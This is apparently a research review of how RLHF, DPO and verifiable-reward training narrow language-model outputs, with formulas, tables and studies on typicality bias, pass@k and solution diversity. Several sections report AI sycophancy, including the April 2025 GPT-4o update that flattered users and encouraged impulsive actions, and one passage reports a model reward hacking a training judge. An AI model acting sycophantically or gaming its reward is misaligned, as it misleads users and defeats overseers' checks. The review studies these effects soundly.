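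For example, a base model might produce one of two equally funny jokes ten times as often as the other. Training without the bias leaves the ratio at 10 to 1. With the bias, if α equals β, the exponent is 2 and the ratio becomes 100 to 1. The bias therefore matters most when many answers are equally good, as in creative writing.

Zhang and colleagues looked for the bias in HelpSteer, a dataset in which raters scored answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness scores, then tested whether the more typical answer scored higher for helpfulness. They estimated α at 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another. *Verbalized Sampling* reports that an answer's odds of scoring higher for helpfulness rose by 42 to 47 per cent when its lead in typicality rose by one standard deviation.

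These estimates are better evidence that the bias exists than of how much collapse it causes. The formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer, while the regression used the average per token. Putting α = 0.57 and β = 0.1 directly into the formula would give an exponent of 6.7. But for answers of 100 tokens, the measured bias corresponds to an exponent of only about 1.06, which would change a ratio of 10 to 1 into 11 to 1. Lowering the penalty β to 0.001 would bring the exponent back to 6.7. The bias could therefore have a large effect when answers are very short or the penalty is weak, but a much smaller one otherwise.

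Typicality may also partly reflect quality, even in the pairs matched on correctness. One of two equally correct answers can be clearer or better organised, and a base model may assign higher probability to clear, well-organised text.

Zhang and colleagues ran a broader check across five base models and four preference datasets, counting how often the preferred answer was also the more probable one. The figure ranged from about 52 to 62 per cent, compared with 50 per cent by chance. They did not control for correctness. One of the datasets, UltraFeedback, was labelled by GPT-4, and agreement there was 58 to 60 per cent. Replacing human raters with a model judge therefore doesn't necessarily remove the preference for typical text.

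### Rare answers that another prompt can recover

Zhang and colleagues found that aligned models can still produce much of the variety that they no longer show by default. When they asked a model five times for a joke about coffee, it told the same joke each time. Their remedy, verbalized sampling, changes only the prompt, which asks for several answers and their probabilities. This can work even if the model always gives its most likely response, because the most likely response to this request is a list of different jokes.

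The table gives average diversity scores across the tested models. A score of 0 means the answers have the same meaning, and 100 is the maximum.

| Task | One answer at a time | A list of five | Five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Stories | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Jokes | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |

Asking for a plain list accounts for 59 to 89 per cent of the improvement, depending on the task. Human raters saw a similar pattern for jokes. On average, they rated the dissimilarity of pairs at 1.83 out of 4 for single requests, 2.93 for lists and 3.01 for lists with probabilities. For poems and stories, they saw little benefit from the plain list but a larger one from adding probabilities.

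*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that verbalized sampling had no consistent advantage over a plain request for many answers. On simple questions with up to 100 answers allowed, GPT-4o reached 92.8 per cent coverage with the plain request and 77.6 per cent with the original verbalized sampling prompt. These questions have a list of valid answers to find, unlike a request for a poem, but the result still suggests that asking the model for probabilities is not essential.

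Preference training often makes a model less likely to give certain answers without removing its ability to give them. In the writing tests, a version of verbalized sampling that first had the model reason step by step raised diversity while keeping quality about the same or improving it slightly, which weakens the idea that all the missing answers were bad. However, Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged the quality, and it may share the preferences of the models it graded.

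A model that can list the options may still be unable to choose among them at random. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) asked models to choose among options that should have been equally likely. More than 94 per cent of calls gave the same option. The favoured option sometimes led by more than 14 points on the logarithmic scale used for token scores, or odds of over a million to one. Doubling the temperature would halve that lead but still leave odds of about 1,100 to 1. The paper links the problem to instruction-targeted post-training in general, so it can't show how much of the problem comes from training on preferences.

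### Longer answers

Length is an easy feature for a reward model to learn. A longer answer has room for more of what a rater is looking for, and it can look more thorough at a glance. If raters choose the longer of two equally informative answers 55 per cent of the time, the reward model learns to score the longer one 0.2 points higher, the same lead as for the rhyming poems. A poem can gain that lead only once by rhyming, but a model can keep adding paragraphs to an answer. If each extra paragraph added another 0.2 points, three of them would multiply the answer's odds by about 400 with β at 0.1.

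Reward models probably don't assign such a steady bonus for length in practice, and a longer answer is sometimes more useful. Kirk and colleagues observed that RLHF models tend to write more, but did not measure how much of this came from raters preferring longer answers. *Verbalized Sampling* cites a possible correction by Huang and colleagues (2024), who adjust a trained reward model's scores for length and style. Any such adjustment needs a way to distinguish padding from useful detail.

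The effects of length and typicality can also oppose each other. Every extra token makes an answer less probable, so a reward for the probability of the whole answer would favour short answers. Averaging the log-probability over tokens avoids this, which is a good reason to use the average when estimating typicality bias, though it complicates the formula for the exponent.

### Agreement with the user

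Sycophancy is a model's tendency to endorse a user's belief even when it is false. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, trace it from raters' choices to the finished model. Suppose that a user states a false belief, and that the reference model agrees with probability p and corrects the user otherwise. With β as the weight of the KL penalty, the ideal result changes the probability of agreement by

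$$\Delta P(\text{agree}) = \frac{p(1-p)(m_1 - m_0)}{p\,m_1 + (1-p)\,m_0}$$

where m₁ is the average of e^{r/β} over agreeing answers and m₀ is the same average over correcting ones. If the model agrees 20 per cent of the time and every agreeing answer scores 0.2 points more than every correction, training with β at 0.1 raises agreement to 65 per cent. If the corrections score 0.2 points more instead, agreement falls to 3 per cent.

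The effect also depends on the model's initial confidence in the right answer. If the model agrees 1 per cent of the time before training, the same reward for agreement raises the figure only to 7 per cent, because there is little sycophantic behaviour to amplify.

Comparing average scores is enough to predict whether training will reduce sycophancy only when training pressure is weak. Suppose all corrections score 0.5, while nine tenths of the agreeing answers score 0.3 and the rest are so warm and persuasive that they score 1. Corrections have the higher average, 0.5 compared with 0.37, so a developer who checked only the averages would expect sycophancy to fall. Under weak pressure, with β at 1, agreement does fall slightly, from 20 to 18 per cent. Under stronger pressure, with β at 0.1, the answers that score 1 become much more common and agreement rises to 79 per cent.

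Shapira and colleagues also worked out when raters' choices lead to a reward for agreement. If the Bradley–Terry model fits the preferences, this depends on the average log-odds that an agreeing answer beats a correcting one, not on the average share of wins. Suppose agreeing answers win 60 per cent of votes in nine tenths of the pairings, but only 1 per cent in the remaining tenth, where the correction is far better. Agreement wins 54 per cent of the votes overall, yet the average reward slightly favours correction, because log-odds give more weight to lopsided results than to narrow ones.

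Raters may favour an agreeing answer because it seems kinder, even when they know the user is wrong, or because they share the user's mistake and think the answer is correct. Shapira and colleagues cite Sharma and colleagues (2024), who found that people were more likely to prefer answers that matched a user's beliefs, even when the analysis controlled for truthfulness and other qualities.

Shapira and colleagues tested public reward models on factual questions in which a user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's answer by asking "Are you sure?" For each prompt, they instructed a model to write 64 answers that accepted the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it. The reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score than the corrections on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of prompts.

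Shapira and colleagues then tested whether these differences predict behaviour. They used best-of-N sampling, which draws several answers from an SFT model and keeps the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more answers increased sycophancy on prompts where the average reward favoured agreement and reduced it on the others. A related model trained with PPO was more sycophantic overall than the SFT model. The best-of-N results are better evidence for the mechanism because they show sycophancy changing in opposite directions depending on whether the average reward favoured agreement.

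The formula also suggests a correction: a developer can subtract β ln(m₁/m₀) from the score of each agreeing answer whenever this number is positive. In the example where agreement leads by 0.2 points, the penalty is 0.2 and agreement returns to 20 per cent. Shapira and colleagues prove that, among all ways of preventing an increase in sycophancy, this one stays closest to the model that ordinary RLHF would ideally produce, but they did not train a model with it. The penalty also requires a reliable way to detect agreement and to recognise when the user is wrong, because penalising all agreement would punish a model for accepting correct statements.

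### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

An update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, gave a public example of these risks. OpenAI began releasing it on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had judged the behaviour unacceptable. It changed the model's system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

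In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In a second post, on 2 May, it said the update had added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes to how the model used memory and newer data. OpenAI believed that together these changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

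Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias towards agreement will be stronger when the person who writes a prompt also rates the answers, because that person is more likely to share the belief in the prompt. This could help explain why thumbs-up feedback is risky, since users give those ratings to answers to their own prompts. The GPT-4o case fits the conjecture but doesn't test it, because OpenAI changed several things at once and published no experiment that separated their effects.

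OpenAI's checks before release also missed the problem. Automated tests of the model's abilities and behaviour generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and decided to release the update. The user trial relied partly on thumbs-up ratings and preferences between answers. If users reward agreement during training, they may also reward it in the trial, so a good trial result is weak evidence that the model is not sycophantic.

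OpenAI later said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch. It also planned to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, which is a more sensible target for advice about health or relationships. But long-term satisfaction takes longer to measure, and it can be hard to tell which answer led to it.

### Do different models give the same answers?

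If raters everywhere favour familiar text, preference training could make models from different companies more alike. *Verbalized Sampling* suggests how this might happen. Base models learn from overlapping collections of text, so they are likely to assign high probability to similar answers, and rewarding typical text would push each model towards those answers.

*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) made the best-known case that language models give strikingly similar answers to open-ended requests. Its main example was the prompt "Write a metaphor involving time", for which it reported that the responses fell into two clusters. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) re-examined this example in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* They plotted the responses, applied clustering methods and had a language model label what each response compared time to. The results of all three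 analyses contradicted the two-cluster description.

Schaeffer and colleagues also objected to the baseline in *Artificial Hivemind*, which compared the similarity of answers to one prompt with the similarity of answers to unrelated prompts. Two metaphors about time will have more in common than a metaphor and a recipe, whoever writes them. When they used a stricter baseline, much of the reported effect disappeared, but some remained. They do not claim to have settled whether models are this homogeneous, but their results show that a high similarity score alone is poor evidence for it.

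Even if models were confirmed to be similar, preferences might not be the cause, because shared pretraining text and similar SFT examples could also make them similar. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that the largest drop in diversity occurs during SFT in some model families and during DPO in others. It also reports that some models' answers were more varied than those they were supposed to match.

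The consequences can extend to what people write. The same work cites a study by Doshi and Hauser (2024) in which AI assistance raised the ratings of individual stories but made the stories more similar. It also cites Padmakumar and He (2024), who found that writing with InstructGPT made essays less varied in content. A writer using such a tool sees their own text improve but not the loss of variety, which is visible only across many writers.

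### Counting only the good answers

A fall in diversity is harmful only if some of the missing answers were worth having. If a base model writes 16 poems, they may all differ because most of them go off topic or turn into a list of links. Training that removes those poems reduces diversity and improves the model.

Quality-adjusted diversity counts variety only among answers that reach a chosen standard. Suppose the base model writes 16 poems about goldfish, each with a different idea, and four are good. After preference training, all 16 poems are good, but they contain only six distinct ideas. Ordinary diversity has fallen from 16 to 6, while quality-adjusted diversity has risen from 4 to 6. If the trained model's poems contained only two distinct ideas, both measures would have fallen.

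We can't tell from the fall in diversity that Karouzos and colleagues measured in Olmo 3's stories how many of the lost stories were good. The comparison by Kirk and colleagues is more informative here because it starts from an SFT model, which had already learned to write summaries. RLHF still reduced variety relative to that model, although the RLHF model's summaries were also better on average.

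Which model is better also depends on how many samples the user can generate. In the example, a reader who asks for one poem has a 25 per cent chance of getting a good one from the base model and is certain to get one from the trained model. Someone who can generate hundreds of poems and discard the bad ones may do better with the base model, because it could keep producing new ideas after the trained model has run out.

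Measuring quality-adjusted diversity still requires a judge to decide which answers are good enough. If the judge scores familiar wording higher, it will reject unusual poems, and the loss of variety will look harmless. Raising the quality threshold can make this worse when the judge's scores don't distinguish originality from error.

### Training on preferences while keeping variety

Developers can try to remove a particular human preference from the reward before training on it. For typicality bias, they could subtract α log π_ref from the score, which according to the formula would return the exponent to 1. This requires an accurate α, because subtracting too much would reward text for being improbable under the base model, including nonsense.

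MARA, the correction by GX-Chen and colleagues, replaces the scores of all answers above a threshold, so it is less sensitive to typicality bias among good answers. The bias can still affect which answers reach the threshold.

*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) proposes MoDA, which adds explicit mode tokens to the prompt to select different ways of answering. The idea comes from multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several learners train together. For the goldfish prompt, one token might come to select rhyming couplets and another free verse. The poems could then vary across tokens even if each token produced a narrow range of answers. The method evaluates capability and diversity together, since a model can easily improve its diversity score by writing worse answers.

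All such methods need a target for how much variety is enough. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* defines a model as collapsed if its answers are more similar to each other, on average, than answers drawn from a target distribution. For a model that simulates survey respondents, the target could be the actual spread of opinion in a population. For the goldfish prompt, it could be a collection of human poems, though the target would then partly reflect the editors' tastes.

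## What training on programmatic checks does to the range of solutions

A pass/fail verifier gives every correct solution the same score, so it lacks the preferences that a reward model learns from raters. The range of a model's solutions can still shrink during reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), because common solutions get more reinforcement than rare ones. Researchers measure this range by how many problems a model solves at least once in many attempts, or by how many different correct solutions it gives to the same problem, and one measure can rise while the other falls.

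### Success in many attempts

The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. No one knows p exactly, so researchers draw N answers, count the c correct ones and use an estimator that Mark Chen and colleagues published in 2021 for models that write code:

$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k} = 1 - \frac{\binom{N-c}{k}}{\binom{N}{k}}$$

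The fraction is the share of groups of k answers, chosen from the N drawn, that contain no correct answer. Suppose a model gives eight answers and two are correct. There are 70 ways to choose four of the eight, and 15 of them include neither correct answer, so the estimate of pass@4 is 1 − 15/70, or 0.79. Putting the observed success rate of 2/8 into the first formula gives 0.68. That method gives estimates that are too low on average, whereas the estimator that counts groups is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions equals the true pass@k.

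Researchers often draw 256 answers to each problem and report pass@256. The estimate for each problem is then 1 if any answer is correct and 0 otherwise, so one lucky answer can make the problem count as solved.

Training can raise pass@1 and lower pass@256 at the same time. For example, a model might solve problem A 50 per cent of the time and problem B 2 per cent before training. After training, it might solve A 98 per cent of the time and B only 0.1 per cent. The table gives the average over the two problems.

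| Attempts (k) | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.26 | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| After training | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.61 |

The untrained model is slightly ahead after only four attempts. With 256 attempts it almost always solves both problems, while the trained model usually solves only A. The trained model can still solve B, but it would need about 3,000 attempts for a 95 per cent chance of doing so. At a fixed k, the score can be the same whether a solution has disappeared or only become rare.

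### Base models catch up as attempts increase

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 base models with versions that other researchers had trained by GRPO on GSM8K and MATH. The trained models did better with one attempt at each problem, but with tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models caught up and then overtook them on every mathematics benchmark. On Minerva, a set of university-level science and mathematics questions, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 per cent more of the problems than its trained version when both had 128 attempts. The paper found the same pattern in programming and in problems that involve pictures.

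Yue and colleagues checked whether lucky guesses could explain this result, since a model can reach the right number through faulty reasoning, and more attempts give it more chances to do so. They read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest GSM8K problems that the models had solved. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23. On AIME 2024, a much harder competition, the counts were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6. These samples are small, but they give no sign that the base model relied more on guessing. Guessing is very unlikely to succeed in programming, where a solution has to pass a set of unit tests, and the curves crossed there too.

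Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR, as developers then practised it, makes solutions the base model can already produce more frequent (sharpening) but doesn't teach new ones. On AIME 2024, the base model solved nearly all the problems that the trained model solved. They also measured perplexity, which is low when a model assigns high probability to the tokens in a text. The base model's perplexity on the trained model's solutions was about the same as on the more typical of its own.

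The perplexity evidence is weaker than the pass@k evidence. It comes from only two problems, with 16 answers each from the base and trained models. Perplexity is also averaged over the tokens in a solution, so it can be low even when the solution depends on one or two steps that the base model would rarely take.

The base model's lead was hard to remove. Six reinforcement learning algorithms gave similar results, and each trained model's single-answer accuracy remained more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256. Sampling 32 answers per problem during training instead of eight helped slightly, as did raising the trained model's temperature until its output was as random as the base model's. Lower randomness therefore explains only part of the loss. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.001 left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much worse.

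Distillation, which trains a model to reproduce a stronger model's answers, gave a different result. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 beat its base model at every number of attempts tested. The small model could therefore learn solutions that it rarely or never found alone. The result doesn't show whether DeepSeek-R1 got those solutions from reinforcement learning or from its much larger base model.

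### Gains that the total conceals

A fall in pass@256 is a net figure, so a model could have gained some problems and lost more. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, argue that RLVR does both. They start from how much a small increase in p adds to pass@k:

$$\frac{d}{dp}\left[1-(1-p)^k\right] = k(1-p)^{k-1}$$

For problem B after training, where p is 0.001, the rate at which pass@256 rises with p is about 198. For problem A, it is effectively zero even before training. More practice on A can make the model's first answer more reliable, but it can't improve pass@256 on A, and it can lower pass@256 on other problems because all problems share the same parameters.

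Developers typically sample 8 or 16 answers per problem during training. If one of eight is correct, the best estimate of p is 1/8, which makes pass@256 equal to 1 to fourteen decimal places. Chen and colleagues call further updates on such problems "overtraining" with respect to pass@256. Only problems with no correct answer in eight attempts still have much room to improve on that measure, and standard GRPO gets no training signal from them because all eight answers score the same.

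Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 7,500 MATH problems for 20 passes. Between the fifth and last pass, pass@1 on two harder problem sets rose only from 37.3 to 37.7 per cent, while pass@256 fell from 75.2 to 70.6 per cent. Over the whole run, the share of training problems that the model solved at least seven times out of eight rose from 16 to 64 per cent, so most of the later training was on problems it already solved almost every time.

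The researchers then grouped the problems by how many of the eight answers were correct and trained a separate version of the model on each group. Training only on problems with no correct answers among the eight raised pass@256 above the base model's level on both of the harder benchmarks. Training on problems with more correct answers tended to lower it, by larger amounts as the number of correct answers rose.

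This result contradicts the view that training against a verifier can only narrow the range of problems a base model can solve, but it is weaker evidence that the model learned new methods. Chen and colleagues gave wrong answers a score of −1, without GRPO's comparison within the group, so every update made a sampled wrong answer less likely. Some of the probability removed from wrong answers can go to correct solutions that the model already produced, but rarely. The model could also already solve many of the training problems occasionally. A model that solves a problem 5 per cent of the time will fail all eight attempts 66 per cent of the time.

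Chen and colleagues also tracked individual problems through an ordinary training run. The base model failed 265 of the 976 held-out problems on all 256 attempts at each. After two passes through the training data, the model solved 70 of these at least once, but by the end it solved only 38. By then it also no longer solved 152 of the 711 problems that the base model could solve. The table groups these gains and losses by the number of correct answers to each problem, counted after training for the gains and before training for the losses.

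| Correct answers out of 256 | Problems gained | Problems lost |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 38 | 152 |
| At least 2 | 17 | 91 |
| At least 5 | 3 | 32 |

Some changes would appear even if training had no effect. A model with a 0.5 per cent chance of solving a problem fails all 256 attempts 28 per cent of the time, and a second round of 256 would then usually succeed. If a problem has only one correct answer across both rounds, chance puts it in the later round half the time, whereas five correct answers would all fall in the later round only 3 per cent of the time. By that standard, only three of the 38 final gains are convincing individually. The evidence for the losses is stronger, since chance alone would produce about as many gains as losses.

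The early gains are somewhat more convincing, because 68 of the 265 problems were solvable at two or more consecutive checkpoints, but a problem that the base model could solve once in 200 attempts would often meet that standard too. Chen's data are good evidence that RLVR makes some rare solutions common enough to find, and that in a standard run more problems become unsolvable than become solvable. They can't show that a solution was absent from the base model.

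Whether training adds new abilities or only sharpens existing ones may not be the most useful thing to establish. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and a base model gets each one right half the time. It solves the whole problem about once in 1,000 attempts. If training raises the success rate on each step to 95 per cent, the model solves the problem about 60 per cent of the time. One can fairly call this sharpening, because the base model could already do each step some of the time, but someone who needs the problem solved has gained an ability that was out of reach before.

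### How rare solutions disappear

The problems most at risk are those that a base model solves occasionally. Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, calls them boundary problems and defines them by a success rate between about 0.2 and 10 per cent. At a success rate of 1 per cent, a group of eight answers contains no correct one 92 per cent of the time, and GRPO then gets no direct signal from the problem. Updates on other problems still change the shared parameters. If these updates make the rare solution less likely before training has reinforced it, training is less likely ever to do so.

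Zhou's remedy, Per-Problem Base Anchoring (PBA), samples eight answers from the base model for each training problem. If at least one is correct, the model trains on the problem with ordinary GRPO. If none is correct, the model receives no reward for that problem, and a KL penalty keeps it close to the base model. This rule protected about 70 per cent of the problems.

On a test set from Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad problems, GRPO raised Qwen2.5-7B's pass@1 from 10.2 to 25.1 per cent but lowered its pass@256 slightly, from 69.1 to 68.3. PBA reached 29.0 on pass@1 and 73.0 on pass@256. Zhou repeated both methods with three random seeds, and PBA scored higher each time. But GRPO's fall of 0.8 points is about as large as the variation between seeds, so this experiment is only weak evidence of the overall loss that Zhou sets out to explain. The counts of lost problems are also hard to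 reconcile, with an average of 201 across all problems but 654 among the boundary problems alone. Zhou's account of how rare solutions vanish is plausible, but these figures don't confirm it.

It also leads to almost the opposite advice from Chen's. Zhou trains on problems the model has some success with and protects the ones it has no success with. Chen and colleagues concentrate on the problems without any success and consider further training on the others likely to do damage. Neither compared its method with the other's. Both favour stopping training earlier. In a single run, Zhou found that a GRPO model at step 300 had the same pass@1 as the final model at step 1,000 but a pass@256 almost two points higher.

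Chen and colleagues turned their analysis into a training method, Bayesian Boundary Gating (BBG). It estimates how much an update on each problem could add to pass@16 and weights the problem accordingly. BBG gives by far the most weight to problems with no success in eight attempts, gives about a third as much to those with one success, and leaves out those with four or more. On OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, BBG raised pass@1 from 28.5 to 37.1 per cent and kept pass@256 at the base model's 78.5. A comparison method, which only reduces the weight of correct answers in each update, raised pass@1 to 38.2 but lowered pass@256 to 74.6.

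BBG therefore gave up about a point of single-answer accuracy to keep four points of coverage. It seems better at preserving the base model's range of solutions than at extending it. Its pass@256 was within half a point of the base model's on three of the four benchmarks and clearly higher only on AIME 2025. That test has 30 problems, so the ten-point gain is a difference of three problems in one training run.

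Part of any gain in pass@1 may come from learning where to put the answer, which has little to do with reasoning. Chen and colleagues found that the base model scored higher on all their benchmarks when the checker accepted a correct answer in any marked box than when it required the answer in a particular position. A verifier rewards correct placement, and a short period of RLVR can teach it.

### Different solutions to the same problem

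A model can keep a perfect pass@k while giving the same solution every time. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test called ModeBench to measure this. Its verifier checks whether an answer is correct and identifies which solution it is. In one task, the model has to colour the points of a network so that no two connected points match, and each valid colouring is a separate solution, or mode. The other tasks involve Python code, algebra, reaching a target number by arithmetic, and choosing ingredients under constraints.

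Counting distinct correct solutions in a fixed number of samples would favour accurate models. Suppose a problem has two correct solutions. One model is right 20 per cent of the time and divides its correct answers equally between them. Another is right 90 per cent of the time but gives the same solution in 95 per cent of its correct answers and the other solution in the rest. In eight samples, the first model produces 1.14 distinct correct solutions on average and the second produces 1.31, even though the second model's correct answers are much more repetitive.

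d'Aliberti and colleagues therefore ask how often two correct answers use different solutions:

$$\text{PCMD} = 1 - \sum_c q_c^2$$

Here q_c is solution c's share of the correct answers, and PCMD stands for pairwise correct-mode diversity. The first model scores 0.5 and the second about 0.10.

Training Qwen2.5-3B with three RLVR objectives on each of the five tasks lowered PCMD in 14 of the 15 comparisons. On the Python task, the untrained model solved 73 of 128 held-out problems in more than one way. After training with Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO, it did so for as few as 22. The verifier gave every solution the same reward, so this is direct evidence for the collapse among equally scored answers that the theory of policy updates predicts.

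Much stronger models are also repetitive. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from July 2026, answered 128 hard colouring problems eight times each. All 1,024 answers were correct, but it gave only 1.16 different colourings per problem on average. Asking more often added little variety. On the Python task, where problems have several hundred valid solutions on average, 512 answers yielded between one and four different solutions. d'Aliberti and colleagues could not determine what caused the repetition because they had no access to the model's earlier training stages.

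D'Aliberti and colleagues' own training method stores one example of each correct solution to a training problem when the model first finds it. Later updates include ordinary supervised training on all stored solutions, weighted equally regardless of how often the model found each one. The model therefore keeps training on solutions that have become rare, without having to find them again. They call the version built on an objective named MaxRL "Re:Max".

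On a model with 0.5 billion parameters, average pass@8 was 90 per cent higher with Re:Max than with Dr. GRPO, and the effective number of solutions was 1.9 times as high. Some of that improvement comes from the change of objective, but adding the same replay to Dr. GRPO also raised accuracy and diversity. When d'Aliberti and colleagues replayed stored solutions in proportion to how often the model had found them, average accuracy was no different but diversity was lower, so replaying each solution equally often seems to account for much of the variety.

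A KL penalty also preserved diversity, but usually with a greater loss of accuracy. It did better than replay on the Python and ingredient tasks, where the model had many solutions before training. A penalty can preserve only the variety that the reference model has, and the model must sample a solution at least once before replay can preserve it.

### Varied wording and varied methods

ModeBench works because a program can tell one solution from another. In most mathematics, two solutions can look different and still use the same method. One might write a line as y = mx + b and the other as mx − y + b = 0, then both continue in the same way. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) call variety in method "approach-level diversity" in *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*. By their definition, two solutions follow different approaches if they differ meaningfully in the mathematical tools they use,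 how they set up the problem or the viewpoint they take, such as coordinates instead of classical geometry.

Standard measures of diversity often miss differences in method. Most correct solutions to a problem restate the same conditions and share some notation, which makes different methods look similar. Rewording makes solutions with the same method look different. When Lee and colleagues had a model make small changes to wording and notation, pairs of solutions with the same method scored as more different on common measures than pairs with different methods.

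They therefore used GPT-5.2 to group correct solutions by approach. On 80 pairs of solutions, its labels matched the human labels 85 per cent of the time, while two human annotators agreed with each other 80 per cent. The main conclusions also held when they used Claude Sonnet 5 instead of GPT-5.2.

Lee and colleagues used this judge to test training methods meant to preserve diversity. DQO rewards differences in meaning, as measured by a network, and DIVER rewards differences in text or equations. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-3B after 100 training steps. Accuracy is given as a percentage on OlympiadBench, and the last column shows the average number of approaches among 16 correct solutions to easier problems.

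| Training | pass@1 | pass@32 | Approaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 15.2 | 60.3 | 2.30 |
| GRPO | 27.8 | 64.4 | 1.79 |
| DQO | 26.5 | 63.9 | 1.85 |
| DIVER, text | 28.2 | 65.9 | 1.52 |
| DIVER, equations | 29.3 | 66.7 | 1.88 |

Every trained model used fewer approaches than the base model, although each solved more problems in 32 attempts. The version of DIVER that rewarded varied text kept the text varied but still lost more approaches than plain GRPO. The easiest way to earn such a reward is to reword a solution that already works, because trying another approach risks a wrong answer. Lee and colleagues traced 80.6 per cent of the rise in textual diversity late in training to solutions that shared an approach. DQO and the equation version of DIVER did slightly better than GRPO with this model, but with Qwen2.5-7B all three training methods did worse than GRPO.

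Lee and colleagues then tried rewarding different approaches directly. They used Qwen3.5-35B-A3B as a judge to group correct answers during training, and gave a higher reward to answers in smaller groups. This also failed. With one form of the reward, the training judge counted 1.66 approaches at the end of training but GPT-5.2 counted only 1.43, even though GPT-5.2 had counted more than the training judge before training. The trained model seems to have learned which differences the training judge would accept, which is a form of reward hacking.

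Replay in d'Aliberti's experiments avoided this problem because a program determined which solutions were different, and the model earned no reward for appearing different. No such program exists for most mathematical proofs or essays, so it is unclear how well the method would transfer to them.

Zhang, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning*, grouped a trained model's solutions by the three-word sequences that recurred in them. The solutions to a problem usually fell into two to four groups, with fewer groups for problems from the training set than for new ones. Here again, wording is only a rough guide to method, so this is better evidence of a fixed style than of lost approaches. The narrowing does seem to be strongest on problems the model has practised, and milder on others.

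### When a wider range is useful

Someone who asks a model for one answer to a school mathematics problem benefits from RLVR and loses almost nothing. In the example with problems A and B, a single answer is right 49 per cent of the time after training, up from 26 per cent before. The untrained model would have solved B at least once in 256 attempts, but that doesn't help a user who asks only once.

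Extra attempts are also of little use without a way to recognise a correct one. The untrained model gives about five correct answers to B in 256 attempts. A program that can check answers will find a correct one, but a majority vote probably won't, because a common mistake could easily appear more than five times. A wide range of solutions is therefore much more valuable when unit tests or proof checkers are available.

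Search and discovery depend even more on rare successes. A researcher who needs one valid proof or one faster algorithm may accept a thousand failures, but a model that repeats the same failed idea a thousand times is no help. In a controlled test, Lee and colleagues compared sets of solutions that had the same size and expected accuracy but covered different numbers of approaches. Sets with more approaches gave better results, whether the final answer came from a vote, a scoring model or a check for any correct solution. The benefit appeared mainly when the model could carry out the alternative approaches.

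Alternative solutions are also useful when circumstances change. d'Aliberti and colleagues took eight answers to a problem, then removed one of the available options, such as an ingredient or a colour, and checked whether any answer still worked. Models trained with replay were more likely to have produced an answer that did.

A developer who plans more reinforcement learning has another reason to keep rare solutions, because GRPO can't learn from a problem once the model has settled on one wrong answer to it. In d'Aliberti's experiments, replay increased the share of groups of sampled answers that gave a training signal.

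Users who can't retrain a model can still recover some variety. d'Aliberti and colleagues found that a higher temperature produced more solutions but sometimes lowered accuracy. Combining answers from two independent models covered more solutions than either alone, because different models concentrated on different solutions.

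## Comparing reward types within one model family

The experiments on preference training and on RLVR used different models, prompts and measures, so the losses of variety they found are hard to compare. The public Olmo 3 checkpoints allow a closer comparison. Karouzos and colleagues measured output diversity in 13 of them, all with 7 billion parameters, on 15 tasks.

### Three routes from one base model

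The checkpoints come from three training routes. The Think route produces a model that reasons at length before it answers. It started with SFT on about 2.3 million worked answers from the reasoning models QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The model was then trained with DPO on about 200,000 preference pairs, and then with reinforcement learning on about 105,000 prompts, using a variant of GRPO with no KL penalty.

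The Instruct route produces a model that answers directly. It starts from the Think model's SFT checkpoint and continues SFT on about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources, including three generations of GPT models. DPO follows, then the same reinforcement learning stage.

RL-Zero skips SFT and DPO and applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model. Four versions have rewards for mathematics, code, precise instructions and general requests. Two more, labelled 3.1, are later versions of the mathematics and code models.

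Most tasks had 500 prompts. With e as the vector that represents an answer's meaning, the diversity score is the average distance over all 120 pairs of the 16 answers to a prompt:

$$D = 1 - \frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{i<j}\cos(e_i, e_j), \qquad K = 16$$

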